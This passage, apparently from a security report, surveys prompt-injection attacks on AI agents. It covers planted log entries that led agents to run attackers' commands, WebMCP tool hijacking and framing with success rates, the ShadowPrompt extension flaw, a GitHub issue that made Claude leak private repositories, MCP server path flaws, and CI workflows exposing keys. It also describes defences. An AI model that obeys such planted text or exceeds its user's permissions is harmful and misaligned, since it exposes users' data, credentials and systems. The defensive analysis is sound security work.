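The harmless controls provide a baseline for the middle column. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of runs on logs that contained no attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. Opus's overall rate on planted logs was no higher than this baseline, although it did sometimes copy the attacker's command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs and never copied a planted command, but it ran other risky ones in about a fifth of the attack runs, so the planted text apparently affected it too. Sonnet recognised an injection in 72%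 of its runs. Noticing an attack evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will do nothing risky afterwards.

Wording made a large difference. GPT-4o ignored text presented as a system override in all five runs, but followed text citing a made-up internal procedure in all five. Devstral's output justified a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the resolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro once detected a suspicious web address in a command, removed it and tried to run the rest, which would still have changed a setting on a live system.

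Six of the planted texts tried to make the agent run the attacker's code, as Tenet's did. GPT-4o complied in 22 of 30 runs under the standard prompt, in 28 when the prompt told it to carry out fixes directly, and in none when the prompt forbade fixes. The two Claude models never ran the attacker's code under any prompt.

The instruction to make no fixes worked far better than Tenet's instruction to distrust outside data. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove why, but one probable reason is that a model can obey a ban on fixes without working out who wrote the text. However, a developer who wants the agent to repair something can't use such a ban.

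Shah acknowledges that one person wrote all the attacks, that a simple pattern match determined which commands counted as dangerous, and that real agents may have narrower tools. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if 160 runs were independent, although each text appears five times. All eight models predate the current generation. The results are more useful for comparing instructions and wordings than for predicting how often a new model would fail.

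### GrafanaGhost

Companies often view logs in a dashboard program such as Grafana, which now has an AI assistant. Noma Security, the company that found ForcedLeak, reported that planted log text could make the assistant leak business data, and named the problem GrafanaGhost. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* reports that hidden instructions made the assistant send the data out in the address of an image, as in ForcedLeak. Grafana normally blocks images from outside sites, but Noma found a flaw in the code that checked their addresses. It also found a word that got the instructions past the model's safeguards.

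Noma said the attack ran in the background and required no user action. Grafana Labs, which develops the program, fixed the image flaw quickly but rejected this claim. Its security chief, Joe McManus, said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the log, even after the assistant had flagged them as malicious. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that data had leaked from its cloud service.

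Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, who wasn't involved, told SecurityWeek that the technique was well known, but that it was less clear whether it would work against a well-secured installation. He said much would depend on whether the AI features were on and whether the network restricted outgoing traffic. The two companies agree that the image check was faulty but disagree about how the assistant behaved. By Grafana's account, the assistant warned the user, which is roughly what it should have done. GrafanaGhost is therefore much weaker evidence of danger than Agentjacking, where agents ran the attacker's command during routine work.

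### Why checks on arrival do little

A site can't reliably limit reports to genuine visitors, because it has to give every browser whatever the browser needs to send a report, and an attacker can extract it. An answer on Sentry's forum, in *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, makes the same point about apps in general and says there is no way to prevent false events automatically. Sentry lets customers replace a DSN or block particular IP addresses, but the new DSN also has to appear in the page's code, and an attacker can switch to another address.

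The shop could pass browser reports through its own server, which would hide the DSN and could limit how many reports each visitor sends. That would help against floods of junk, but a single false report would still get through, and one is enough for an injection. Requiring a login would keep out only people unwilling to create an account, and the shop would lose reports of every crash that happens before a customer logs in. Authentication doesn't help with server logs, because the company's own software writes the entries and the attacker's words are inside a genuine one.

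Matomo recommends removing common injection phrases from tool output, which should stop crude attempts with few drawbacks. However, Tenet's text was written to resemble a normal repair note, and a filter strict enough to remove every suggested command would also remove useful information from real error reports.

Trained detectors did no better on logs. Of the 32 planted texts Shah tested, Microsoft's detector and an open-source one each caught one, and Google's caught none. A fourth, from Amazon, doesn't inspect tool results. The detectors recognised the same attacks without the surrounding log entries. Shah suggests that timestamps, log levels and service names make the text look like normal operations, whereas detectors are trained mostly on blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. Shah reported the gap to Google, which replied that its reward programme doesn't cover bypasses of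 its AI guardrails.

### Giving the agent less text and fewer powers

For many questions, the agent doesn't need the visitor's words. The shop has a list of its pages and advertising campaigns, so ordinary code can match each analytics record against the list and give the agent the shop's own titles and campaign names. A record that matches nothing can go into a count of unknown values. Search terms are harder to handle this way, because the unexpected ones are often the most interesting. The software could show those directly to the owner and leave them out of the agent's context.

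Similar code could reduce an error report to the type of error, the file, the line number and the number of visitors affected, after checking that the file and line exist in the shop's own program. A false report could then waste the agent's time on working code but couldn't include a suggested command. The agent wouldn't see the full message, which often contains the clue that explains the bug, but the developer could read it separately and describe the relevant part to the agent.

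If the agent needs the full text, its powers have to be limited instead. Shah recommends letting it read records freely, requiring a person's approval for changes, and blocking the most dangerous commands. Software outside the model can enforce these rules even if the model treats the planted text as genuine. Approval is a weaker safeguard here than it looks because the planted command resembles an ordinary repair step, as the blog post *Agentjacking* points out.

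Tenet has released agent-jackstop, a free set of security settings for Cursor and Claude Code that limits the damage from a false report but doesn't make the agent better at recognising one. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) describes its main control as a list of approved network destinations, with everything else blocked. An agent that accepts a false report then can't download the attacker's program or send credentials out. Other settings require approval before each command and block access to folders where developers keep their keys. The package also tells the agent to treat tool and log output as untrusted, although a similar instruction failed in Tenet's own tests.

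## Scripts, frames and page tools supplied by other companies

A typical online shop loads analytics and error-tracking scripts, advertisements, a help chat and perhaps a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) from other companies. The analytics and error-tracking scripts run inside the shop's pages, so whoever controls one can change what a shopper's browsing agent reads there. How much each supplier can do depends mainly on whether its code runs in the page itself or in a frame.

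### Scripts and frames

When a shop's page loads a script from another company, the browser runs it as part of the page. The same-origin policy applies according to the page's address, regardless of where the script came from, so the outside script has the same powers as the shop's own code. It can read and rewrite any text on the page, record what the visitor types, and send requests to the shop's server as the logged-in visitor. It could also add a sentence to the shop's product description, which a filter for customer reviews wouldn't cover.

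A frame is an area of the page where the browser displays another page. If that page has a different origin, its scripts can't read or change the shop's page, and the shop's scripts can't read the frame. The two pages can exchange messages, but each page's code controls which messages it accepts.

This separation applies to code and may be lost in the agent's input. A screenshot shows a page and its frames as one picture. An accessibility tree may also include a frame's contents, if the agent's software collects each frame's tree and joins them. The model may then be unable to tell where the shop's content ends and another company's begins. An agent that reads the page's raw HTML usually misses the frame's contents, because the HTML contains only the frame's address.

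Many common embeds use both methods:

| Embed | How sites usually load it | Who can rewrite the page | What an agent may read from the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics or error tracking | A script | The supplier | No visible frame |
| Advertisement | A script that fills the ad space, and a frame for the advertisement | The ad company, but not the advertiser | The advertiser's text and pictures |
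| Help chat | A script that adds the chat button, often with a frame for the conversation | The chat company | The greeting and the chat's answers |
| CAPTCHA | A script, and a frame for the test | The CAPTCHA company | The test's instructions |

The frame protects the shop from an advertiser, but not from the ad company whose script runs next to the frame. A supplier can also change its script at any time, and the browser loads the new version without the shop's approval.

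### Advertisements

Anyone who pays can supply the text and pictures of an advertisement. The ad company stores the advertisements and selects one for each visitor, so the shop's owner may never see the one that a shopper's agent reads, and has no copy to delete. Ad companies usually review advertisements before showing them, but Unit 42 found that attackers have also tried to influence AI reviewers.

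An advertiser confined to a frame has about as much power over an agent as a customer who writes a review, because both can add text that the agent may read but can't change the rest of the page. There is little evidence on how well such attacks work in advertisements. Shapira and colleagues considered an attacker who buys an advertisement, but their tests used comments. An attacker who took over the ad company's script would be far more dangerous, because that script can alter every page that loads it.

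### How a page offers tools to an agent

WebMCP gives scripts another way to influence an agent. It lets a page offer functions that an agent can call directly instead of finding and clicking the right buttons. The bicycle shop could use it to offer a tool that checks whether a part fits a particular bike.

Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, part of Google's documentation for the Chrome browser, describe how this works. A script on the page calls a function named `registerTool` and supplies

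- a name for the tool;
- a description in plain language;
- an input schema, which lists the tool's parameters and can describe each one;
- optional labels about how the tool behaves;
- the code to run when an agent calls the tool.

A site can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by adding attributes to it.

The agent gets a tool's name, description, schema and labels, and the origin of the page that registered it, but not its code. When the agent calls the tool, the browser runs the code in the page and returns the result, which enters the agent's context. The code has the same access as the rest of the page's code, including the user's logged-in state, according to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026). Each new page has to register its own tools, and a page can add or remove tools while an agent is working.

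The agent may be built into the browser, belong to a browser extension, or run in a web page as a chat widget. By default, an agent in a web page can use only the tools of its own origin. For example, if a help chat's script runs directly in a shop's page, the chat has the shop's origin and can use all the shop's tools. If the chat runs instead in a frame loaded from the chat company's origin, it can use only the tools that the shop shares with it, in addition to any from its own origin.

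### Malicious manifests and contaminated outputs

Chrome for Developers (2026) describes two ways to attack an agent through WebMCP. In a malicious manifest, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters, as the supplier of an MCP server could. This requires control of the page or of a script in it. In a contaminated output, a legitimate tool returns text that contains an outsider's instructions. For example, any customer who can post a review could plant instructions in the output of a shop's tool for fetching reviews.

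A Microsoft engineer had described both routes before the trials began. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) added a third in the opposite direction, in which an agent's input to a tool can carry an injection into a site whose own agent reads that input.

Huang also pointed out that a tool can collect private data without any planted instruction. A clothing shop's search tool might ask for the user's age, location and pregnancy status, as well as her size and budget. An agent that knows these details may fill them in, because the schema lists them as ordinary parameters. A filter that looks for instructions would not flag this tool.

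### What the browser enforces

The browser enforces only some of WebMCP's security settings. The others are labels that the tool's author sets, and their effect depends on the agent.

| Setting | What it does | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| `tools` permission policy | Prevents frames from other origins from registering tools unless the page allows it | The browser |
| `exposedTo` | Lists the other origins whose pages may find and run a tool | The browser |
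| `readOnlyHint` | States that the tool only reads information | The agent, if its developer chooses |
| `untrustedContentHint` | States that the tool's output may contain text from outsiders | The agent, if its developer chooses |
| `consequentialHint` | States that the tool does something serious or irreversible, such as transferring money | The agent or browser, if its developer chooses |

A page lets a frame register tools by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame. A page from a different origin than the frame can use one of those tools only if `exposedTo` lists the page's origin and the page requests tools from the frame's origin by name.

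These rules control what web pages can do, but they don't necessarily keep tools away from an agent in the browser. Klepper and Beaufort link to an example extension whose agent finds and runs tools in frames from other origins. So if the shop lets a chat company's frame register tools, a shopper's agent could choose from both companies' tools.

Sharing a tool with other sites has risks even when the tool only reads data. Chrome for Developers gives the example of a tool that returns a user's favourite products, which reveals something about the user to any site allowed to call it. It advises owners to share such a tool only with sites they would give the data to directly.

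The three labels help when the tool's author is honest. A shop that marks its review tool with `untrustedContentHint` tells the agent to treat the output with more suspicion. The label applies to the whole tool, so a shop that returns its own specifications and customers' reviews through one tool would have to mark both as untrusted. It would be better to use a separate tool for each.

An attacker can leave out the warning labels, which are off by default, and falsely mark a tool as read-only. An agent that asks for confirmation only when a tool can change something might then run it without asking. The specification for the parent protocol, the Model Context Protocol, requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The documentation for agent-browser, a program agents use to operate websites, likewise states that a page's labels can't override the program's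 controls. It also warns that filtering by domain doesn't stop a page from giving a false description of what a tool does. By contrast, Chrome for Developers notes that Chrome's example extension always trusts the labels, so that developers can see what the labels can do.

Neither of the browser's rules applies to a malicious script that runs directly in the shop's page, because both compare origins and the script has the shop's origin. The agent would see the script's tool listed under the shop's address, next to the shop's real tools.

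### An unfinished standard

WebMCP is still experimental. According to its status note, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft report that is neither a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard nor on the way to becoming one. W3C minutes (2026) show that in June the community group had begun moving the work to a working group, which can produce standards. On 2 December, Microsoft still described WebMCP as a proposal in the community group.

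The security review is also incomplete. According to W3C, in May 2026 the group had not yet drafted a formal threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. A draft existed by August. The privacy reviewers and the consortium's architecture group had not yet officially responded, according to the minutes of that month's meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). One participant said security was among the architecture group's biggest sticking points, partly because people confuse WebMCP with other features.

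Sites can already use WebMCP on live pages through origin trials, in which a browser maker enables an unfinished feature for websites that register. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) planned a trial in Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated a general release in version 157. It left protection against prompt injection to the agents and recorded no position from the makers of Firefox or Safari. On 26 November 2026, Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* still listed the feature as an origin trial while describing a change in version 160, which suggests that the general release has been delayed. Microsoft offers its own trial in Edge from version 159. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that WebMCP also works in ChatGPT's built-in browser.

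### Tools injected by a compromised script

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do with page tools after compromising a script that the website loads from another company, such as an advertising kit or a code library on a shared server. The compromised script could change which tools the agent saw.

The researchers gave agents four tasks: finding an article and saving it to a knowledge base, preparing and emailing a sales report, buying a product online with a discount code, and updating a graphics driver. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server. They recorded separately whether the agent completed the user's task.

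The two main approaches tried were tool hijacking and tool framing. In tool hijacking, a third-party script gives a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, either by removing and replacing the original or by registering the name first. In tool framing, the script leaves the legitimate tools in place and adds another whose description makes it sound like a necessary step.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | User's task completed |
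|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a legitimate tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register its name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Describe a new tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Put the same claim in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combine several methods | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Hijacking succeeded almost every time because the model selected a tool by its name and had little chance of detecting that the tool was malicious. Newer models were hardly better. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both called the malicious tool in every run of the two hijacking attacks. With the false description, the newer models averaged 59%, compared with 74% for the two older ones.

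These attacks would be harder to notice than the low completion rates for hijacking suggest. The malicious tool in the experiment usually broke the task at its first step, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could return a normal-looking result and let the task continue. The framing attacks already worked with little disruption, since the agent finished the user's task in more than 80% of runs. The researchers didn't test whether users would notice the attacks.

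### When and how the tool appears

Replacing a tool worked in every run where the script finished the change before the agent started. It never worked when the script made the change after the agent first read the list of tools, even if the agent had not yet called one. Lee and colleagues describe the first call as the deadline, but their figures suggest it is the first reading of the list. The failure of later changes is also hard to reconcile with the 94% in the table, which comes from runs where the script waited for a trigger during the session.

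The framing attacks worked less often the later the tool appeared, but there was no sharp cutoff. A tool with a false description succeeded in 82% of runs if it appeared before the agent had handled any sensitive data, in 62% if it appeared afterwards, and in 28% if it appeared just before the final action. The success rate for the version with the long description fell from 38% at the first of these points to zero at the last.

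The change in Chrome 160 affects the early deadline by letting a page signal agents to wait, currently for up to ten seconds, until all its tools are ready. This prevents an agent from starting with an incomplete list, but it may also give a slow-loading malicious script time to register a tool before the agent first reads the list.

The wording of the tool's definition also mattered. Agents never called a new tool with a neutral name and description. One with a plausible business name succeeded in 39% of runs, even though its description only mildly warned against skipping it. Descriptions with official-looking tags, such as a claim that a payment-card standard required the step, succeeded in only 17%. Plainly telling the agent to always call the tool before a particular step worked much better.

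The long description was 1,203 words, mostly filler about security certifications, with the instruction in roughly the first 40 words. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the instruction and completed the legitimate task in all 40 runs. Chrome's documentation recommends at most 500 characters for a description. An agent that truncated longer descriptions to that length would probably keep the instruction and remove the filler, so rejecting the tool would be safer.

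The experiments gave conflicting results for `readOnlyHint`. In a detailed test on one task, a tool called `audit_logger` with this label and no false description succeeded in 87% of runs. In a broader test on four tasks, a differently named tool that relied on the same label succeeded in 6%. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the signal and call the label an effective channel in its own right. But they also report that the name `audit_logger` alone made agents call the tool, so the name may account for much of the 87%.

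All these results come from a polyfill (a script that imitates a browser feature) and agents that ran outside the browser. Chrome has since moved the interface and changed parts of it. The hijacking figures are the most sensitive to such differences because they depend on how the browser handles a repeated name or a removed tool. The framing figures depend more on how models interpret descriptions, so they should carry over better.

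### What an agent adds to a script's reach

Compromised scripts were a risk to sites long before WebMCP. A script that can register tools already controls the page, so the agent added little to the attacks that Lee and colleagues measured. The shopping cart and delivery address belonged to the page under attack, and a malicious script could usually have copied them without an agent.

An agent, however, can have access to much more information than the page does. Huang assumed that an agent may inherit the user's identity from the browser, have access to browsing history and payment information, and see the content of several websites. Suppose a shopper's agent looks up an old order in the shopper's email and then visits the bicycle shop's site. The same-origin policy prevents a script in the shop's page from reading the email, but the script can register a compatibility checker with a parameter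 for "details of previous purchases", and the agent may copy those details from the email into the parameter.

Many shops place the payment card fields in a frame from their payment company, so that scripts in the shop's page can't read the card number. An agent that has the number could still pass it to a malicious tool in the shop's page.

An agent can also let an attacker act on other sites. A script in the shop's page can use only the shopper's account at that shop, whereas an agent that follows an instruction in a tool description may open the shopper's bank or email. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether injected tools can make an agent work across sites. Wang and colleagues tested agents with ordinary page content instead, and those agents did carry private data from one site to another.

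An attacker whose script runs on the page could also write instructions into the page's text without using WebMCP, and Chrome for Developers acknowledges that agents face this threat with or without it. A tool has two advantages for the attacker. Its parameters specify exactly which data the agent should supply, and the agent doesn't have to open a suspicious address or post anything in public. The agent only calls what looks like one of the shop's own tools, and the tool's code sends the data out.

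### Limiting what outside scripts can register

Lee and colleagues tried two defences. They tied each tool's name to the origin that registered it, and rejected a second registration from any other origin, to prevent hijacking. They also restricted the data that tools from other companies could receive, to counter framing. The attack success rate fell to zero for all five attacks in the table. The agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

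The results show that software can stop the leak even when the model is still fooled, but the defences aren't ready for use in a browser. The researchers enforced the rules in their own software, which sat between the agent and the page. They also don't explain how tying a name to its first owner stopped the attack in which the malicious script registered the name first.

A browser would also need to know which company's script had registered a tool, and ordinary JavaScript offers no proof of this. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a prototype that emulates such proof. A script that registers a tool receives a handle that establishes it as the owner, so another script can't remove the tool unless the owner leaks the handle or offers a function that removes tools on request. The prototype also monitors what tools do to the page, but it may fail to identify which tool made a change. To block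 hidden behaviour inside a tool, the browser itself would have to run the tool in isolation.

A site owner can reduce the risk now by keeping other companies' scripts off pages where agents handle orders or accounts. If a script has to stay, the owner can give the browser a hash of the approved file, and the browser will refuse any altered version. This works for a fixed code library but not for an ad company's script that changes every week. The owner can also put a widget in a frame from another origin and leave out `allow="tools"`.

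A simpler option for a shop with no page tools of its own is to disable page tools with the `tools` policy, since permission policies generally let a site turn off a browser feature in its own pages as well as in frames. No script in the shop's pages could then register a tool through the browser, but a script could still rewrite the text that agents read.

### ShadowPrompt

A frame can also become dangerous because an agent's own software trusts it. Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt* describes how a flaw in a CAPTCHA frame let any website send prompts to Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which had over 3 million users. The user only had to visit the attacker's page.

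The extension accepted a type of message meant for its introductory demonstration and passed the prompt inside it to Claude. It checked that the message came from an address ending in `claude.ai`, which allowed any subdomain to send one. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA made by another company, Arkose Labs. An outdated version of that CAPTCHA, still on the server, contained a cross-site scripting flaw.

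The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker's page loaded the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame.
2. The page sent the frame a message containing code. The CAPTCHA didn't check who had sent the message and displayed its text as HTML, so the code ran inside the frame.
3. That code sent a prompt to the extension.
4. The extension recognised the `claude.ai` address and gave Claude the prompt as a request from the user.

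In a demonstration, Koi Security stole a token that gave lasting access to a user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The company says an attacker could also have exported the user's chat history with Claude or sent emails in the user's name.

The same-origin policy worked throughout and stopped the attacker's page from reading the frame directly. But the page could still send messages to the frame, and the CAPTCHA accepted messages from any sender. The websites that used the CAPTCHA to keep out bots were not involved in the attack. The weakness was in Anthropic's extension, which trusted a supplier's code as much as Anthropic's own site because both were under one domain.

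The extension had to reject the prompt before it reached the model. Training a model to distrust web pages and tool results would not have helped, because the prompt arrived as the user's own words. Sehwag and colleagues found that most models follow user messages far more readily than text from those other sources.

Koi Security reported the problem on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepts these messages only from the exact address `https://claude.ai`. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because users of older versions were still exposed while the faulty CAPTCHA remained online. Arkose Labs learned of the flaw on 3 February and fixed it on 19 February. Koi Security confirmed both fixes on 24 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the attack in March.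 Koi Security advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later of the extension.

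## Repositories and files read through connected tools

A tool can work as its supplier intended and still give an agent an attacker's text. GitHub, which hosts software projects, supplies an MCP server that returns whatever people wrote in a project's issues. At the bicycle shop, the developer's agent could use this server to read the public repository of design code, and the same connection would give it access to the private payment code.

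### What outsiders can write

A repository holds a project's files and their history. If it is public, strangers can usually post text alongside the files, such as issues and comments, without anyone's approval, and can propose changes to the files themselves.

| Text | Who can write it | When an agent is likely to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Anyone with an account | The developer asks about open issues |
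| Pull request (a proposed change) | Anyone with an account | The agent reviews the change |
| Review comment | Anyone with an account | The agent revises the change in response |
| Commit message (a note on a change) | The author of the change | The agent reviews the history or drafts release notes |
| README (the project's introduction) | The maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they accept | The agent starts work on the project |
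| Dependency (an outside library the project uses) | The library's maintainers | The agent installs, debugs or checks the library |

Files from outsiders also reach the developer's own computer as downloads, email attachments and clones (full copies) of other people's projects. A coding agent may read them with its built-in file tools or through a file-system MCP server. The agent usually cannot tell reliably from a README's text who wrote it.

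Checking a repository beforehand may not reveal the danger. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports on a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code to a reverse shell. A reverse shell is a connection that lets an attacker control the developer's computer.

Having an agent check a library for security problems is also risky, because the agent has to read the library. In 2026 the AI Now Institute described an attack that spread instructions across a library's source code to mislead agents doing this check. It needed only Claude Code in auto-mode or OpenAI's Codex in auto-review, with no malicious plugin, MCP server or configuration file.

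### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how a public issue could expose private repositories. Their demonstration account had a public repository with a Pac-Man game and several private ones. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack then went as follows:

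1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository, asking for more information about the game's author.
2. The user asked Claude to look at the open issues there.
3. Claude fetched the issues, and the attacker's text entered its context.
4. Claude read the user's private repositories.
5. Claude opened a pull request in the public repository that contained what it had found.

Anyone could then read the names of the private repositories and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The issue, which Willison quotes, was a nontechnical statement that the author deserved more recognition, with a request for additions to the README. Such requests are ordinary in issues.

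By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "Always Allow" instead.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner attribute the harm to the order of the calls rather than the server's code. GitHub lets strangers open issues in public repositories, and the user was allowed to read the private repositories and open a pull request, so each call was legitimate. The researchers call this sequence a toxic agent flow and conclude that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server. GitHub can still make the attack harder because it decides which tools the server offers and what the server returns.

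The researchers published one successful attack and no success rate, and the same issue might fail on a newer model.

### One repository per session

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recommend letting an agent work with only one repository per session. Their example rule compares each call to a repository tool with the calls before it. If an earlier call named owner *o₁* and repository *r₁*, and a later one names *o₂* and *r₂*, the rule blocks the later call whenever

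o₁ ≠ o₂ or r₁ ≠ r₂

In the demonstration, this would have stopped Claude at step 4. The user could still have asked it to fix every issue in the game.

The rule also blocks legitimate work. If the bicycle shop's checkout fails because the public design code and the private payment code no longer match, the agent needs to read both. The developer would have to run two sessions and manually copy the relevant details between them.

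The rule covers only repository calls, so data can still leak through other tools. The shop's agent could read customer records from the database and publish them in a pull request while working in a single repository. A search across all of a user's repositories might need a separate rule, because the call may not name a specific repository.

Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules. A developer can get some of the same protection by giving the agent an access token that covers only the public repository. GitHub then rejects any request for private code, whatever the model generates. The researchers consider such tokens too rigid for many agents, but the tokens suit a developer who only wants help with public issues.

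### What GitHub changed

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls to public repositories for secrets such as access keys. Its remote MCP server now blocks a call that contains one, though most users can override the block. GitHub acknowledges that scanning doesn't stop leaks of other private data. The salary in the demonstration would have passed the scan, since it doesn't look like an access key.

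In December, GitHub (2025) also announced that the server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and some hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests by default. This helps against instructions that a human reader can't see, but the text of the GitHub issue used in the demonstration was visible.

Lockdown mode, a new optional setting, would have been more useful. In public repositories, it withholds text written by users without push access, the right to change the project's files directly. The server returns an error if the agent requests an issue opened by one of these users, and it leaves out their comments when the agent requests the comments on an issue.

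A user had proposed a filter like this soon after the demonstration. DevClass called the idea interesting but crude, because it would also hide many useful contributions. GitHub's documentation lists jobs for which projects may switch Lockdown mode off, including sorting issues and detecting spam. An agent doing these jobs has to read text from strangers, so the setting can't protect it.

Lockdown mode also had a flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a server shared by several users ran its access checks with the credentials of the first user who logged in. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that these checks could be wrong for other users and let outsiders' text reach the model.

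The December update also lets developers enable individual tools. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save context space, but it can limit the damage from prompt injection too. A developer who only wants issue summaries can leave out the tools that publish anything.

### Path checks in the file-system server

In all these cases the server worked as intended. If a server also has programming errors, planted text can make an agent do things that its user never permitted.

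Anthropic's file-system MCP server lets an agent read and write files in folders the user has approved. Beber's *EscapeRoute*, a report from the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in how the server confined the agent to those folders.

The first was in the comparison of folder names. The server accepted a path *p* if it began with the same characters as an approved folder *d*. If the user had approved `/work/shop`, the server would therefore also accept `/work/shop-payroll`, a separate folder next to it. A correct check requires that

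p = d, or p begins with d followed by "/"

An attacker could exploit this flaw by planting text that makes an agent list, read or change files in any folder whose path begins with the path of an approved folder.

The second flaw involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files or folders. The server looked up where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the approved folders. But the code that handled this error was written for files that didn't exist yet. It checked only the folder containing the link and allowed the request if that folder was approved. An agent could then read or change any file that the server's account could access. An attacker who can write anywhere can usually also run code by changing a file that the computer loads at login.

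Beber's demonstration proves that the checks failed, but it doesn't show how easily a stranger's text could exploit that failure. The attacker in his test was a local user who created the symbolic link and typed the requests to Claude. A remote attacker would need another way to get a link into an approved folder. A cloned project could provide one, because Git repositories can store symbolic links. During the test, Claude remarked that it had accessed a folder outside its approved list and that this might be a vulnerability, but only after the access.

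Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), on the name comparison, and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), on the links, advise users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1.

### Three flaws in the Git server

Anthropic also maintains an MCP server for Git, which many MCP server developers treat as a reference. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes three flaws in it. An attacker could exploit them by getting text into the agent's context, for example through a README or an issue, without access to the computer.

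| Flaw | Check that failed | What planted text could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server didn't compare the requested path with its `--repository` setting, which is meant to limit it to one repository | Reading any other repository on the computer |
| CVE-2025-68143 | The `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, accepted any folder | Turning a folder of private files into a repository, then reading or deleting the files |
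| CVE-2025-68144 | The `git_diff` and `git_checkout` tools passed text to Git without checking whether Git would treat it as an option | Overwriting a file outside the repository |

The third flaw resembles SQL injection, and ordinary code could fix it too. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now rejects values that begin with a hyphen, as Git's options do, and checks that each value refers to a real point in the project's history. Fixing the flaw in OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) required adding the missing comparison between the requested path and the setting. Anthropic removed the `git_init` tool from the server.

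These fixes took nearly six months. Cyata first reported problems on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic classed the report as informative the next day. Anthropic reopened the case in July, after Cyata showed that an attacker could run code, and accepted the report in September. The fix followed on 17 December. The Hacker News (2026) covered the flaws in January and, like Cyata, gives 2025.12.18 as the fixed version.

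Reading a private file through the Git server only brought its contents into the agent's context, so an attacker who wanted to steal them also needed the agent to have a tool that could send them out.

### Git and file tools together

Cyata's most serious attack combined the Git server with the file-system server. Git can run other programs while it processes files, and a repository's settings determine which ones. The attack needed both servers because the Git server had no tool for writing those settings and the file-system server had no tool for running programs.

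An agent with both servers could follow planted instructions to create a repository in a folder where it was allowed to write, then use the file-system server to change the repository's settings to name the attacker's program. An ordinary Git command would then run that program with the developer's permissions. The file-writing tools built into many code editors could replace the file-system server in this attack.

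A security review of either server alone could easily miss this, because a file that is harmless to one program may contain commands for another. Someone reviewing only the file-system server might conclude that the worst an agent could do was damage files in one folder. Cyata therefore advises developers to check which servers run together. A developer with *n* servers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is 45 pairs for ten servers.

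Removing `git_init` stopped the version of the attack that Cyata demonstrated, but the attack may still work if the approved folder is already a repository, as most coding projects are. If the agent can write to that repository's settings, a later Git command could still start a program named there. Cyata says some tools have become stricter about settings files since its tests. A developer can also deny the agent write access to the settings folder, since ordinary coding rarely requires it.

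### Agents that a stranger can start

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker had to wait for a user to ask the agent for something, but in a build pipeline an outsider can start the agent directly.

A build pipeline is a set of automatic jobs that test a project's code and publish new versions. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, where each job is called a workflow. A workflow can start whenever someone opens an issue, posts a comment or proposes a change. Many projects have added coding agents to these workflows to label issues, answer questions or review code. The workflow often gives the agent secrets, because the agent needs a key to use the model and a token to reply on GitHub.

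*PromptPwnd*, which Daelman wrote for the security company Aikido in late 2025, describes the resulting weakness. A workflow in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, inserted the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The agent could edit issues and had access to several keys. In a private copy of the repository with test keys, a planted issue made the agent write the keys into the issue's text, where a real attacker could have read them. Google fixed its workflow within four days. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern but doesn't name them.

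Google's workflow defended against command injection by storing the issue's text in variables, so that the shell (the program that runs typed commands) would treat it as data. However, the text still went into the model's prompt.

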